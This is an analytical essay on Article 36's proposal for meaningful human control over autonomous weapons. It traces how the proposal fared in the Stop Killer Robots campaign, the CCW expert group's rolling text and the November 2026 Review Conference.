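Several states told the GGE that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 responded with twelve questions about weapons that apply force based on sensor data without further human involvement. Five are about whether something is acceptable, such as a weapon that identifies people by biometric characteristics, or one whose users do not know what else it might attack. The other seven are about whether a proposed rule is reasonable, for example that users should set the number of strikes in each attack. Article 36 invited these states to answer the questions using existing law.

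This is a good way to test their claim. If governments that trust the same law gave different answers, the law would not give the clear guidance they say it does. But disagreement alone would not prove that a treaty is needed. Brehm noted in 2017 that some participants in the debate preferred guidance on legal reviews, a statement of best practices, or a manual on how to interpret IHL.

Some governments pointed to weapon reviews as a safeguard. In an April 2016 briefing paper, Article 36 objected that these reviews have no international oversight body and no agreed standard. At the time, fewer than thirty states were known to have a review procedure. Article 36 also found no evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of use.

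More reviews would not solve the main problem, because reviewers compare a weapon with existing law. If the law has no rule on target profiles that change during use, they have nothing specific to apply. Article 36 foresaw that a state might approve a weapon's ability to change its profiles, then argue that later changes needed no new review because the weapon was the same. States also tend to review a weapon before acquiring it, whereas commanders choose the area and duration for each use. Article 36 still wanted states to conduct reviews, which would be needed to check that target profiles were understandable.

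Another objection is that better technology will spare civilians. Britain told the GGE in March 2019 that emerging technology could improve military decisions and provide more precise weapons with smaller explosive charges. In the vehicle example, if a better profile matched all 4 military vehicles but only 1 of the 12 civilian ones, four strikes on different matching vehicles would hit an average of 0.8 civilian vehicles (4 × 1/5) instead of 3.

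Article 36 accepted that Britain might be right, but noted that states had set no clear limits on the explosive force of such weapons in populated areas. It also suggested that commanders making legal judgements should not assume that the weapon itself will recognise and avoid harm to civilians. An army could still install protections for civilians in the weapon, but only as an extra margin of safety. The drawback of this cautious rule is that a commander might have to reject an attack that a well-tested protection would have made safe enough.

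### Do operators keep control in practice?

Air defence systems offer some evidence of how people supervise weapons that can select and fire at targets. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) used public sources to catalogue 28 of these systems, which at least sixty states have operated. They also examined five incidents in which air defences shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft. They concluded that automation had left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role. Operators had little to do in normal use, but had to notice and correct the machine's errors within seconds. Many of the short-range systems could reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it.

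Their most detailed case is the American Patriot system. In two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people. The battery that hit the British jet had mistaken it for a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were based on the many types that exist worldwide, not on the threat known to exist in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

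This supports Article 36's demand that users understand what a target profile may match by mistake. But excessive trust in machines does not explain every incident. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, disregarded correct information from the ship's own instruments and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the instruments more.

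The study has important limits, some of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. Many technical details are secret, and so are the rules crews follow, so the catalogue shows what the systems may be able to do more clearly than how armed forces use them. All five incidents are failures, so they cannot show how often operators supervise these systems successfully. Bode and Watts also support a treaty based on meaningful human control, and both Moyes and Brehm commented on drafts of their report. The evidence about the Patriot is still strong, because much of it comes from official inquiries and a US Army researcher who had worked on the system for years.

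The findings also count against Article 36's view that missile defences are largely acceptable, because operators can lack real control even when these systems stay within the limits on area and targets that Article 36 pointed to. The United States has used a similar point to argue against the word "control". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), it holds that an operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex could control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little judgement.

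Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's decisions. They add that operators should be able to abort an attack. Article 36's 2019 outline includes a duty to understand the system, but no separate duty to give operators enough time to question it or a means of stopping it. Its 2016 list of elements had included the potential for timely intervention. Limits on area and duration would not have given the Patriot crew more than a minute to decide.

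## How far the proposal shaped the campaign and the Geneva talks

Only states can turn Article 36's proposal into law. UNIDIR and the researchers Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the NGO with the idea of meaningful human control, but not with its 2019 treaty structure. The evidence that the structure had any influence is therefore that later documents contain rules and phrases that match it. Many other groups also advised states, and a match is weak evidence where one of them was giving the same advice.

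### Inside the campaign

Article 36 was a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and could influence it from within. The campaign's main demand was a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which 22 states had endorsed by March 2018. The campaign also called on states to "specify the necessary human control" over the selection and engagement of targets and over individual attacks in *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), its briefing note for the GGE meeting that April.

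The note follows Article 36's thinking closely. The campaign argued that control is meaningful only if the technology is predictable, the user has relevant information, and a person can judge and intervene in time. These conditions correspond to three of the four elements Article 36 listed in 2016, and the campaign treated the fourth, accountability, as dependent on control. The campaign also wanted states to explain how they control the weapons they already own, a request Article 36 had made in 2013.

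The campaign still asked for a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, but it based the definition on the absence of meaningful human control, much as Article 36 had done in 2016. The campaign proposed a new CCW protocol that would require such control over attacks and prohibit weapons that do not allow it. Article 36 had called for both the requirement and the prohibition in April 2013.

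In November 2019 the campaign published elements for a treaty, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had prepared. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains them. The treaty would cover all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. It would ban systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, for example because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or impossible to explain. It would also ban systems that select people as targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. Positive obligations would require meaningful human control over all other systems in the category.

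The campaign's elements follow Article 36's structure almost exactly and use the term "target profiles". The main difference is that they start with a general obligation to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". Human Rights Watch argued that this obligation would close loopholes, extend the treaty to policing, and cover algorithmic decisions throughout the targeting process. The obligation could therefore cover some of the decision-support systems that Article 36's category leaves out.

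Article 36 and Human Rights Watch belonged to the same coalition and are unlikely to have produced such similar structures independently. They published them in the same month, so the dates do not show who borrowed from whom, and they may have worked out the structure together. Article 36 did have parts of it earlier, having proposed the general obligation in 2013 and described the sensor-based category in August 2019. Human Rights Watch added precedents from existing treaties. It compared the general obligation to article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which states the principle of distinction before later articles give the detailed rules.

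The ban has become one part of a wider set of proposed rules, as Article 36 had recommended, and this structure has lasted. In a more recent report, Human Rights Watch again called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest. In 2018 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, described its work as keeping human control by banning fully autonomous weapons. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, it now summarises its policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told the GGE that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

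### The talks up to 2019

Governments were more receptive to the phrase "meaningful human control" than to a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Filling the Empty Box* that the phrase was easy to understand and ambiguous enough to bridge different positions. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that CCW states negotiate a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The United States and some other major military powers opposed this.

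Those who accepted the phrase did not agree on what it required, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box". Their solution differs from Article 36's. By default, a person would select each target or choose among targets that a program suggests. States would then negotiate exceptions, such as letting a missile defence system fire by itself while an operator supervises and can veto its choices.

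The talks also began to move away from definitions. On 26 March 2019, the day Moyes addressed the GGE, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control said that his group was pleased to hear states turn from defining the technology to discussing how to control it. Article 36 had been asking for this shift for years. But in the same statement, Asaro credited the distinction between control by design and control in use to another group, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) (ICRAC, 2019).

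The change was also incomplete. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that many states wanted to concentrate on the human element in 2019. But India still proposed to define the weapons partly by their ability to learn or to redefine their own mission. At a late-night session in August, Russia repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic of the weapons. Most states continued to use the term "human control", but the American delegation insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report. Brazil and others objected.

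Article 36 and the Geneva talks influenced each other. Britain used the term "target profiles" at the GGE in March 2019, and the chair's draft included it in June, before Article 36 published its paper of that name in August. Article 36 gave the term a much fuller meaning, but the term's appearance in later documents is weak evidence that their drafters took it from the NGO.

In November 2019 CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of which the GGE had agreed in 2018. The new one, principle (c), concerns "human–machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The "quality and extent" of this interaction depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

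Moyes reviewed the principles one by one in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He welcomed principle (c) for linking human involvement to compliance with the law, but found that it gave little guidance on what that involvement should be. Its term "operational context" might mean the circumstances of a particular attack, or only that the weapon will be used at sea. He considered the principle "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

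He was harsher about other principles. One affirms that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which no state had denied, and omits human rights law, which governs the use of force outside armed conflict. Another suggests that new technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law. Moyes replied that commanders can always comply, if necessary by not attacking, and that the wording implies there is no problem with current practice. He also thought the principles on accountability missed the danger that an army might authorise a weapon to operate so freely that its commander remains formally accountable for results for which he or she is not reasonably responsible.

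France and Germany presented the eleven principles as a political declaration, but Moyes pointed out that the principles' stated purpose is to guide further work. They include neither of Article 36's proposed bans and set no limits on area or duration. By the end of 2019, states at the talks had therefore taken up much of the subject Article 36 raised but adopted almost none of its proposed rules.

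### Similar advice from others

iPRAW is a panel of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel that began work in March 2017. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, the German Foreign Office funds it. In 2019 iPRAW told the GGE to start from human control, and warned that attempts to separate automation from autonomy could become a distraction.

It illustrated this with two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at their source. A definition based on autonomy would treat them alike. But good design and continued supervision might give people enough control over the interception, whereas someone must understand the situation at the enemy's position and make a legal judgement before the counterattack. This is a clearer argument for starting from human control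 than any Article 36 had offered.

Article 36 had argued in 2016 that a weapon is less predictable when it operates over a larger area or for longer. iPRAW disagreed on this point, saying that limits on time and space may help a commander reduce harm but do not make the system itself more predictable. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "predictable", since iPRAW was describing a technical property of the machine and Article 36 was concerned with what would happen in an attack.

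Article 36 had made its argument years before iPRAW existed, so the panel may have adopted some of it. But delegates who moved away from definitions in 2019 could have been following iPRAW, whose German funding gave it a separate way to reach governments.

The ICRC is an even more plausible alternative source, because states treat it as an authority on IHL. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) wrote that an operator supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all others.

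These recommendations closely resemble Article 36's outline, which had appeared eighteen months earlier. The ICRC also knew the NGO's arguments, since *Expert Meeting*, the report of a meeting it held in 2016, includes a chapter by Moyes on meaningful human control over individual attacks. But the ICRC had its own legal expertise and work on the subject. Where a later UN draft matches both organisations' proposals, nobody can tell from the text alone which of them persuaded the drafters.

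### The rolling text

The idea of a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest became known as the two-tier approach. Similar ideas spread beyond Geneva. In January 2023 a Council of Europe committee report, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), proposed a two-part "intermediate solution" between an outright ban and no regulation. Later that year CCW states instructed the GGE to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected these elements in a rolling text and revised it between sessions.

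Article 36 tried to shape this text directly by circulating its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) before the August 2024 session to help delegations prepare their talking points. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that by November the text included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement.

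Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, its comments for the March 2025 session, welcomed this combination of a prohibition and a positive obligation, which it said had wide support. It said the rolling text had two major gaps: no clear requirement for users to understand a system and its likely effects in the context of use, and too little attention to weapons that target people.

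Article 36 also criticised the description of an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" of weapons and technology, because this could imply that everything must be in one physical unit. The GGE's final text of September 2026 refers instead to components "operating together". This change fits Article 36's criticism, but the criticism may not be the reason for it. Aurel Sari reports in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the chair said he wanted to avoid terms that delegations might understand differently. An intermediate draft had moved the other way, to "functionally integrated" components. Sari worries that the new wording is too loose, since it might cover any sensor in a network that is merely capable of contributing to an attack.

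The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the sentence "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take. Much of the content resembles Article 36's 2019 outline, but the rules are often weaker:

| Subject | Article 36, November 2019 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
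|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that apply force based on sensor data that no person has evaluated | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention |
| Targeting people | Ban | No ban |
| Lack of control | Ban on systems too complex for meaningful human control | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
| Changes after activation | Ban on systems that change their target profiles without a commander's approval | States should ensure that systems cannot "significantly" modify mission parameters without human intervention |
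| Area and duration | Users must limit both | States should limit both, as well as target types and the number of engagements |
| Understanding | Users must understand the weapon and what else matches its target profile | States should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand its capabilities and limitations |

The limit on the number of engagements goes further than Article 36's outline, which raised the number of strikes only as a question. But the final text drops the November 2024 version's separate prohibition on weapons without human control. A lawyer could try to argue that the text still implies this prohibition, because it bans weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with IHL and describes human judgement and control as "needed" for compliance. Türkiye rejected any such reading, saying, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and human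 judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL".

The December 2025 version also avoids the word "meaningful" and instead uses the context-dependent wording that Article 36 had opposed. In September 2026, two organisations held a side event at the GGE with the phrase "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, as listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

### The missing ban on targeting people

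The ban on targeting people has fared worst of Article 36's main rules. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants asked for it again at an online consultation in January 2026. By then the chair was urging delegations not to suggest new ideas.

Earlier drafts had offered a partial substitute. The November 2024 version would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Article 36 saw this as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, and asked for something better. The December 2025 version mentioned only "military objects", and the draft the chair circulated in July 2026 had no such restriction.

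The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the September session, asked states to restore the restriction. A tank is almost certain to remain a military objective until the weapon strikes, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers for an hour may be back in civilian use by then.

The ICRC also proposed a ban on systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words resemble the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the rest matches Article 36's rule. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It added that police forces might acquire them.

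States did not act on this. Supporters were still campaigning for the ban in December, when *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called on states to revisit it.

### September and November 2026

The July draft required human judgement and control, with four specific measures. In a statement at the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep two of them: an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the system. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that control by a machine would not meet the requirement.

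The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

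In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the work on elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November. During the conference, the ICRC appealed to states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That figure measures support for binding rules in general, not for Article 36's version.

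The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States and Russia had already argued in March that existing law was enough (bdnews24, 2026). Türkiye had also told the GGE that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. Because all 128 CCW member states had to agree, some observers and former military officials suggested that states should prepare to consider a process outside the convention.

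The talks ended early on 21 November. The member states agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing", but added that it could have been much worse.
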